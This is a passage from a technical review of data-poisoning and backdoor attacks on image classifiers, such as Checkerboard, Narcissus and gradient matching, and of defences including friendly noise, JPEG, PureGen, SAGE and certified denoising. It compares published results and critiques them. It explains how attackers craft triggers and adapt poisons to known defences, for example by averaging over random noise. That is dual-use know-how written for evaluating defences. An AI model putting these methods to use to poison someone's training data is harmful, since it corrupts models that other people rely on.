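In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern of alternating lighter and darker pixels. The attacker computes this pattern without training images, a loss or any model, including a substitute network, then adds it to randomly chosen images of one class.

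With a budget of 10, poisoning 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images made a ResNet-18 assign the attacker's class to 95.72% of triggered test images, compared with 5.20% for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned model's test accuracy was 94.55%, slightly above the unpoisoned model's 94.14%.

The attack was less efficient in other settings. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached a success rate of 83.76% with a budget of 16, but this took 520 poisons, or 40% of the images in the chosen class. Two small transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were also harder to attack, with success rates of 50.23% and 35.77% for 20 poisons.

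The next table compares the three backdoors on CIFAR-10, using Yang, Huang and colleagues' own tests.

| Attack | Trigger in training images? | Success with 20 poisons | Success with 500 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | No | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | Yes | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Checkerboard | Yes | 95.72% | 100% |

Every attack in the 20-poison test had a perturbation budget of 10. In the 500-poison test, each older attack used its own published settings, so the perturbations were not equally large. The researchers were also promoting their own attack, and they measured 61.3% for Sleeper Agent, well below the 85.27% that Souri and colleagues measured. Even so, differences of that size are too small to explain the gap in the 20-poison test.

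### Whether sharp regions explain Checkerboard

Liu and colleagues claim that data poisoning attacks in general exploit sharp regions of the loss. Their reasoning assumes that the attacker needs a small perturbation that greatly changes an image's gradient. Checkerboard's attacker never calculates a gradient or looks for suitable images, so the attack cannot depend on finding sharp regions around particular images.

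A simpler explanation is that the model learns the checkerboard pattern as one more feature of the class. Yang, Huang and colleagues compared it with other fixed patterns, using 20 poisons and a budget of 10 for each. A random pattern of lighter and darker pixels changed pixel values by the same amount as the checkerboard but had a success rate of only 4.15%, so the arrangement of the changes matters, not just their size. They chose the checkerboard because it stands out from the smooth variation of natural images.

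The poisons could still have a raised loss that training then lowers. When Yang, Huang and colleagues ran ABL on the poisoned data, the poisons' losses were similar to those of clean images or higher. This explains why ABL, which identifies poisons by their low loss, left the backdoor working on 97.63% of triggered images. But these are losses at the poisons themselves, not at nearby points, so they don't show whether the loss peaks sharply there in input space.

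Two other defences in the paper rely on sharpness in weight space. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method based on SAM, left the attack success rate at 94.81%. D3, which moves the weights away from their starting point on the assumption that the backdoor lies in a sharp minimum, left it at 95.61%. Neither result is direct evidence for or against Liu and colleagues' claim about inputs.

The sharp-region explanation is best limited to attacks that search for a perturbation to match a chosen gradient or set of features. It may describe those attacks well, but it is not needed to explain how a model learns a pattern that the attacker repeats across images with the same label.

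Whether the noise defence would stop Checkerboard is a separate question, and an untested one. Yang, Huang and colleagues tried 19 existing defences and several image filters, but none of them adds random noise to the training images. A rough calculation suggests that noise might not hide the trigger. Suppose the network detects the pattern by multiplying each pixel value by +1 or −1 to match the checkerboard and averaging the results. The trigger adds 10 to this average. Bernoulli noise of 16 adds zero on average, with a standard deviation of

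$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.29 \quad \text{over the whole image,} \qquad \frac{16}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 3.1 \quad \text{over a 3-by-3 patch in three colours}$$

The trigger is about 35 times the noise over the whole image and about three times the noise in a small patch, so the network could still detect it. But training with noise penalises sensitivity to pixel changes, which might discourage the network from learning such a fine pattern. The calculation also leaves out friendly noise, which depends on what the model has already learned.

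A Gaussian blur of moderate strength, which averages neighbouring pixels, cut the original attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.67%, with an accuracy of 93.08%. The researchers then switched to a coarser checkerboard and increased the number of poisons from 20 to 100. Against the same blur, the new attack succeeded 70.84% of the time. Because they made both changes at once, the test does not separate their effects.

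### Whether an attacker can plan for random noise

An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the poisons to get around it. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against such attackers, because developers who publish or widely share a defence cannot count on keeping it secret.

Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker might plan for the friendly noise, which follows a known procedure and stays fixed during training. They argue that the random noise makes adaptation impractical. Bernoulli noise has two possible values for each pixel, so an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible noise patterns. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values if each colour is counted separately, and $2^{3072}$ is a number with 925 digits. Uniform and Gaussian noise have infinitely many patterns, and the victim draws a new one at every training step.

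The standard reply is that the attacker does not have to consider every pattern. They only need poisons that work well on average, and they can estimate an average from a sample. In research on attacks against trained models, this approach is called expectation over transformation. Let $B(\delta, \theta, \nu)$ be the gradient-matching loss when the poisons carry random noise $\nu$. The attacker minimises

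$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[B(\delta,\theta,\nu)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} B\big(\delta,\theta,\nu^{(k)}\big)$$

where $\nu^{(1)}, \dots, \nu^{(K)}$ are random draws. If $B$ has a standard deviation of $s$ from one draw to the next, the estimate has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{K}$. A hundred draws reduce the error to a tenth of $s$, whether there are a thousand possible patterns or $2^{3072}$.

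The victim's training relies on the same principle and uses at most 80 noise patterns per image in an 80-epoch run. Sleeper Agent normally optimises its poisons over 250 steps, so an attacker who drew new noise at every step would sample more patterns per poison than the victim does. Attackers already handle random crops and flips this way, as Liu and colleagues mention, although there are far fewer possible crops and flips.

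Averaging helps the attacker find the best perturbations for a noisy victim, but it does not guarantee that the attack will work. If noise has smoothed the loss enough, even the best perturbations may match the target's gradient poorly. FrieNDs could therefore resist adaptive attacks because of this smoothing, but the number of noise patterns is not a good reason to expect that it will.

### The adaptive test

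Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive version of Sleeper Agent in which the attacker prepares for randomly drawn Bernoulli noise as well as crops and flips. In another version, the attacker also prepares for fixed friendly noise taken from earlier training runs. Both tests used 24 poisoned datasets and 40 epochs of training.

| What the attacker prepared for | Success, undefended | Success, FrieNDs-B | Accuracy, FrieNDs-B |
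|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 83.48% | 21.52% | 89.76% |
| Crops, flips and Bernoulli noise | 80.25% | 31.05% | 89.69% |
| Crops, flips, Bernoulli and friendly noise | 79.08% | 30.50% | 88.42% |

The paper's conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot succeed" is too strong. It is based on the success rates being within a standard deviation of one another, but both adaptations raised success against the defence by about 9 points, or more than 40% of the original rate, so that the backdoor worked on about three in ten patched images. Both also slightly lowered success against undefended models, as one would expect if the attacker had given up some strength in ordinary training to prepare for noise.

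The increase could be due to chance. The reported errors for the defended models are between 8 and 9.5 points and follow the same formula as before. If they are taken at face value, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of preparing for Bernoulli noise runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 34. The true errors may be smaller, because the paper reports an error of 3.48 points for EPIC-0.1 on the same attack. If the errors here were that small, the rise would be almost two standard errors. The test therefore doesn't show whether adaptation helps.

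Adding friendly noise to the attacker's preparation brought no further gain. Friendly noise may be hard to anticipate, or the attacker may have prepared for the wrong patterns. The victim fits its friendly noise to its own weights and to the finished poisons, so the attacker can only guess at it using patterns from earlier runs. However, the attack that included these patterns lowered the defended model's accuracy by a further 1.3 points, which the paper does not explain.

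Liu and colleagues do not report how many noise patterns the attacker sampled at each step, or whether they trained the attacker's own network with the defence on. A stronger evaluation would vary both, give the attacker more optimisation steps, and check whether the poisons' gradients still match the intended gradient once the victim's noise is added. It would also include attacks that are stronger to begin with, such as SAPA.

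A study would also need more data. If the attack either fully succeeded or fully failed on each model, the study would need about 330 poisoned datasets for each version of the attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 21.5% to 31%. Fewer would be enough if success varied less between models, or if the researchers used the same classes, patches and base images for the original and adapted attacks and compared the results in pairs.

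Gradient matching also needs to be tested with an attacker who expects the noise. FrieNDs-B stopped it completely, but that attacker had not prepared for noise. Preparing for a defence can make gradient matching far more successful, as Borgnia and colleagues found when they tested image mixing. They also found that adding Laplace noise to another defence stopped an adapted attack, which is encouraging for noise in general. However, FrieNDs uses different noise, and Liu and colleagues do not report testing it against any adapted single-image attack.

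## Removing the perturbation or the poisoned images instead of adding noise

Noise-based defences leave the attacker's perturbation in the image and aim to disrupt its effect. Other defences train the model to resist poisons, alter every image to remove the perturbation, or find the poisoned images and discard them. In one large set of tests, even ordinary JPEG compression did better than FrieNDs-B against three attacks.

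### Training against simulated poisons

Adversarial poisoning, which Geiping and colleagues propose in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, makes new poisons throughout training and teaches the model not to fall for them. For each batch, the defender:

1. puts each image into a "poison" group with probability $s$, and uses the rest as stand-in targets;
2. gives the targets a wrong label, namely the most common label in the poison group;
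3. perturbs the poison group with five steps of gradient matching, so that its gradient resembles that of the wrongly labelled targets;
4. updates the model on the perturbed poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their correct labels.

The correctly labelled targets counteract the poisons, and their effect grows as the poisons move their predictions further from the correct label. In the earlier three-class example, the target starts with a probability of 0.95 for its true class, and its residual with the correct label has a length of 0.06. If poisons change its probabilities to (0.47, 0.50, 0.03), the length grows to 0.69.

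A real attacker typically uses 250 optimisation steps on a substitute network, but the defender needs only five because they have the actual network in its current state. Each step still requires differentiating through a gradient, which probably explains why this defence took four to seven times as long as FrieNDs. The strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in the earlier comparison are probably values of $s$.

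Unlike FrieNDs, this method needs an attack to simulate. Geiping and colleagues point out that if this attack overlays a faint copy of the target on each poison, the method becomes Mix-Up, a simpler defence.

### Rewriting every image

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

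$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

With a rounding step of 40, a clean strength of 5 and a poisoned strength of 15 both become 0, so the attacker's change disappears. But strengths of 15 and 25 become 0 and 40, so rounding can also enlarge a 10-point change. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which erase more of both the perturbation and the picture.

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, use generative models to move each image towards what a natural image looks like. One version uses an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number $G(x)$, which is low for natural-looking images. It repeatedly moves the pixels downhill and adds a little Gaussian noise $n$:

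$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x G(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\; n$$

The other version, PureGen-DDPM, uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image in small steps and then removes it with a trained network. Too few steps leave the perturbation in place, and too many erase the picture. Bhat and colleagues chose 150 energy steps or 75 diffusion steps for training from scratch. Around these step counts, a purified image is closer to the original photograph than to the poisoned version. For CIFAR-10, they trained the generative models on about 70,000 ImageNet pictures, so the training data did not include the images to be cleaned.

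PureVQ-GAN, by Branch and colleagues, rebuilds each image from a fixed set of 512 learned codes. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors, each vector is replaced with the nearest code, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the codes. A second network, trained to tell real images from rebuilt ones, pushes the decoder to produce sharp images. The 64 codes can carry at most $64 \times \log_2 512 = 576$ bits, compared with 24,576 bits in the original pixels, which leaves little room for an arbitrary perturbation.

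The rebuilt images reportedly have a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.6 pixel levels or less. That accuracy is surprising for a 576-bit description. It may help that the main model has 300 million parameters and was trained on the same 50,000 images it later rebuilt, 1% of which were poisoned.

Mendata, the method by Huang and colleagues, instead compares the training data with a reference set that is mostly clean. It looks for small perturbations that make the features of the untrusted images follow the same distribution as those of the reference images. It measures the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which equals

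$$\max_{f}\; \Big(\operatorname{mean}_{\text{untrusted}} f - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{reference}} f\Big)$$

where $f$ ranges over functions that change no faster than their input. One step trains a network to play the part of $f$, the next adjusts the images to close the gap, and the two steps alternate.

Huang and colleagues report that Mendata stops more attacks than friendly noise when the models are about equally accurate. In their TinyImageNet tests, most attacks succeeded against both fixed friendly noise and fixed Gaussian noise.

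### Noise and rewriting on the same poisons

The next table gives Branch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for three attacks on a ResNet-18. The victim trains from scratch for gradient matching and Narcissus, and fine-tunes a pretrained network for Bullseye Polytope. The number in brackets is the standard deviation across ten Narcissus triggers, one per class. PureGen-EBM is the energy-based version.

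| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Narcissus: success | Accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.84% | 43.95% (33.60) | 94.89% | 46% | 89.84% |
| EPIC | 10% | 85.14% | 27.31% (34.00) | 82.20% | 42% | 81.95% |
| FrieNDs | 0% | 91.15% | 8.32% (22.30) | 91.01% | 8% | 87.82% |
| JPEG | 0% | 90.00% | 1.78% (1.17) | 92.94% | 0% | 90.40% |
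| PureGen-DDPM | 0% | 90.93% | 1.64% (0.82) | 90.99% | 0% | 91.53% |
| PureGen-EBM | 1% | 92.98% | 1.39% (0.80) | 92.92% | 0% | 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.80% | 1.64% (0.91) | 94.61% | 0% | 91.43% |

FrieNDs stopped gradient matching as well as the rewriting methods did, but let more of the other two attacks through. The Narcissus rates between 1.39% and 1.78% are practically equal. A model with 91% accuracy would wrongly assign about 1% of images from other classes to any given class, so these rates are close to what we would expect without an attack.

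PureVQ-GAN kept the most accuracy under Narcissus, but the comparison may favour it. Branch and colleagues recommend purifying test images too, but do not say whether they did so in these tests. If they did, the purifier may have erased part of the Narcissus trigger before the images reached the model, whereas FrieNDs does not alter test images.

### Where the figures come from

The figures in every row except the last are identical to those in PureGen's main table. PureVQ-GAN has six authors, including all five who wrote PureGen, so it almost certainly reuses the earlier paper's results. The table is therefore not a separate test of FrieNDs.

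Bhat and colleagues do seem to have run FrieNDs themselves. The only baselines they mark as taken from another paper are for a different kind of attack, which lowers overall accuracy, and their appendix lists several versions of EPIC, FrieNDs and JPEG on the same poisons. Across the 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, no attacks succeeded against FrieNDs-G and one succeeded against FrieNDs-B, which is much stronger evidence than the original 20 runs.

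The appendix also shows that the main table reports a favourable version of each baseline for each attack. The JPEG row uses quality 25 for gradient matching, 75 for Narcissus and 50 for Bullseye Polytope. A real defender does not know which attack to expect and has to pick one setting, but quality 50 works for all three.

| Single setting | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Narcissus: success | Accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: success | Accuracy |
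|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrieNDs-B | 1% | 91.16% | 8.32% | 91.01% | 8% | 87.80% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% | 91.70% | 1.70% | 91.83% | 0% | 90.40% |

JPEG did better on all six measures, though its leads on gradient matching are small.

PureGen's results are not comparable with those in the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, because its attacks were much weaker before any defence. Gradient matching succeeded 44% of the time in PureGen and 75% in the 2022 paper. PureGen probably used a budget of 8 instead of 16, since Yang and colleagues measured a similar 45% at a budget of 8 with the same 200 epochs of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 46% of the time against a victim who fine-tuned the network, compared with 100% against a victim who trained only the last layer. PureGen also gives the share of poisoned images in the fine-tuning test as 10% in one place and 1% in another.

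Bhat and colleagues also tested a weaker form of Narcissus, because they applied the trigger at test time at its training strength instead of amplifying it as usual. Han and colleagues measured an undefended success rate of 91.2% for Narcissus, about twice the rate Bhat and colleagues found.

### One class, and longer training

The 8.32% for FrieNDs against Narcissus hides an uneven result. The worst class for FrieNDs-B had a success rate of 71.76%, so the other nine must have averaged

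$$\frac{10 \times 8.32 - 71.76}{9} \approx 1.3\%$$

In other words, the defence failed badly for one trigger and held for the rest.

These models trained for 200 epochs. When Bhat and colleagues trained for 80 epochs, as in the original FrieNDs tests, the average fell to 1.42% and the worst class to 2.77%. Longer training may have weakened the defence, as it may have done against Sleeper Agent. But each class had only one trigger, and a single bad case accounts for the difference.

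Stronger versions of Narcissus narrow JPEG's lead or reverse it. The next table shows average success rates from a separate set of tests. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means altering every image in one class.

| Defence | Budget 8, 10% poisoned | Budget 16, 1% poisoned | Budget 16, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.27% | 83.63% | 99.35% |
| FrieNDs-B | 30.87% | 18.06% | 71.28% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 31.14% | 21.67% | 90.48% |
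| JPEG, quality 25 | 16.95% | 11.85% | 79.28% |
| PureGen-EBM | 52.48% | 7.35% | 77.50% |
| PureGen-DDPM | 6.38% | 5.21% | 69.38% |

At quality 50, JPEG was no better than FrieNDs-B in any of these tests. Larger perturbations more often survive JPEG's rounding. PureGen-DDPM gave the best protection, but no defence in the table was adequate when the attacker altered the whole class with a budget of 16.

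### Larger images, other networks and running time

Bhat and colleagues also ran the full FrieNDs defence on TinyImageNet, which Huang and colleagues had not done. The attacker used gradient matching on 0.25% of the images, and the victim trained a ResNet-34. FrieNDs cut the attack's success rate from 26% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 65.20% to 42.74%. PureGen-EBM also cut the success rate to 2% and kept accuracy at 63.27%, while JPEG compression left the success rate at 10% and accuracy at 60.01%. The FrieNDs settings came from CIFAR-10, so better tuning might reduce the accuracy loss, but a developer who reused them would get a much less accurate model.

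FrieNDs protects networks other than ResNets. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, FrieNDs-G cut attack success from 20% to 5% on MobileNetV2 and from 14% to 1% on DenseNet121. However, the attack was weak on both networks even without a defence.

Noise from FrieNDs still let some attacks succeed when the victim used a frozen feature extractor. When the attacker did not know the extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 93.75% of the time without a defence, 33.33% with FrieNDs and never with JPEG. When the attacker did know it, in a test on CIFAR-100, FrieNDs cut attack success from 98% to 19% and accuracy from 70.09% to 60.90%. JPEG cut attack success to 8% but accuracy to 50.42%. PureGen-EBM did better than both, with 6% attack success and 64.98% accuracy.

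FrieNDs roughly tripled the time needed to train one model on the hardware that Bhat and colleagues used, from 3,690 seconds without a defence to 11,502 seconds. PureGen-EBM took 4,613 seconds, including purification but not the training of the generative model. Liu and colleagues had reported only 37 minutes for a FrieNDs run, on different hardware and with fewer epochs, so the threefold increase may partly reflect the implementation.

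### What JPEG's success says about sharp regions

JPEG compression does not use the classifier, its loss or its gradients. The success of JPEG compression shows that many poisons depend on fine pixel detail that a crude change can destroy. One would expect this if each poison sat in a narrow high-loss region, because compression would probably move it out.

But the same result would follow without any sharp region. All the Narcissus poisons for a class carry one faint pattern, and compression may erase most of it before the model can learn it. Changing the pixels could work just because the perturbation is fragile, so the success of a noise defence is weak evidence that the noise worked by flattening the loss.

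Bhat and colleagues repeat the sharp-region explanation as background but do not test it. They report that poisoned images have higher energy than clean ones, but this energy comes from a model of natural images and measures how unusual the pixels look, not the classifier's training loss.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training on compressed poisons and measuring the loss around them. If the attack failed while the loss stayed as steep as in an undefended model, flattening would not be necessary for protection. If the loss became flatter, the experimenters would still need to check whether it also became flatter around clean images.

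JPEG is also a fixed procedure that an attacker can plan for, just as Checkerboard was designed with blurring in mind. Bhat and colleagues tested their own method against an attacker who plans for it. They included the energy-based model in the search for a Narcissus trigger and report almost no loss of protection. Their main results don't include such a test for JPEG.

### Filtering with a few confirmed poisons

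SAGE, by Han and colleagues, removes suspected poisons instead of changing them. Its default version needs 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, made up of two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. It compares every other training image $i$ with these references and calculates

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between two images' features, and $\tau$ sets how much the nearest references count. SAGE removes the image if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its class and 0.2 to the other 18 references. Then $\hat{g}_i$ is about 0.78, so SAGE removes the image.

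The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. SAGE does not fit anything to the 22 verified images, which are too few to train a classifier on.

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 setting with feature collision, Bullseye Polytope or gradient matching. It discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the training data, including the poisons, and none of these attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time. SAGE was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It was also less effective against backdoors. Narcissus still worked on 13.1% of triggered images, and three other backdoors worked on 27.2% to 46.2%.

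In the gradient-matching test at a budget of 16, SAGE removed only about 900 images, yet accuracy fell from 94.86% to 89.86%. Deep k-NN removed 225 images in the same test and ended with 90.07% accuracy. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the defended and undefended models may have trained under different conditions.

Getting confirmed poisons takes more work than one might expect from the number 22. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector who picks images at random has to check about 200 to find two poisons. An inspector who misses 86% of the poisons, as the experts in Zeng and colleagues' study did with pixel-only backdoor poisons, would have to check about 1,400. The clean references also have to cover the classes evenly. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of 180 to 220.

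An attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that a defender could learn little about the rest from two confirmed examples. Han and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. They also do not compare SAGE with FrieNDs.

Their EPIC results offer some separate support for the idea that only a few poisons drive gradient matching. At a budget of 16, EPIC cut the attack's success from 95% to 5%. It discarded about 20,000 images but only 60 of the 500 poisons, while discarding that many images at random would have removed about 200 poisons. Most of the remaining 440 poisons must have been harmless on their own, unless losing 40% of the data weakened the attack in some other way.

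### What a certificate guarantees

Every result so far concerns particular attacks, and a new attack might do better. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) proves a limit on what any attacker can do with a small enough change to the training images. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the whole training set, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and trains a classifier. The defender repeats this many times with new noise, and the classifiers vote on each test image.

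Suppose a classifier trained this way gives a test image its most common label with probability $p_A$. If the attacker moves the training set a total Euclidean distance $R$, that probability is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - R/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise makes the original and altered datasets hard to tell apart, and nothing done afterwards can make them easier to tell apart. The majority vote therefore cannot change while $R < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The guarantee holds for any attack method and does not depend on whether the loss is sharp.

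The guaranteed distance is small. Even if 1,000 classifiers all agree, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about $2.46\,\sigma$. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, changing every pixel value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 moves the image a distance of 3.48. At $\sigma = 1$, the largest noise level in the transfer-learning tests, the certificate would not cover even that one image, and a standard attack alters 500. The method also requires a lot of computation. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure its certified accuracy.

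FrieNDs has no such guarantee. The friendly pattern depends on the unprotected image, so it can carry information about the attacker's change that the random noise doesn't hide. Bernoulli noise does not hide small changes either. With an amplitude of 16, a pixel value of 100 becomes 84 or 116, and a value of 101 becomes 85 or 117, so the possible results never overlap. With Gaussian noise they do overlap, but drawing new noise in each of 80 epochs gives the model 80 noisy versions of every image, which would shrink the guaranteed distance by a factor of about nine.

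In practice, denoising protects far beyond what its certificate covers, and can do so with a single trained model. In transfer-learning tests where the attacker knew the extractor, Hong and colleagues used denoising with $\sigma = 0.1$ to cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to between 0% and 4%, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. FrieNDs-B protected less well and reduced accuracy far more in the test by Liu and colleagues, although the two set-ups differ. When the victim trained from scratch, attack success rates with denoising were 2% to 16%.
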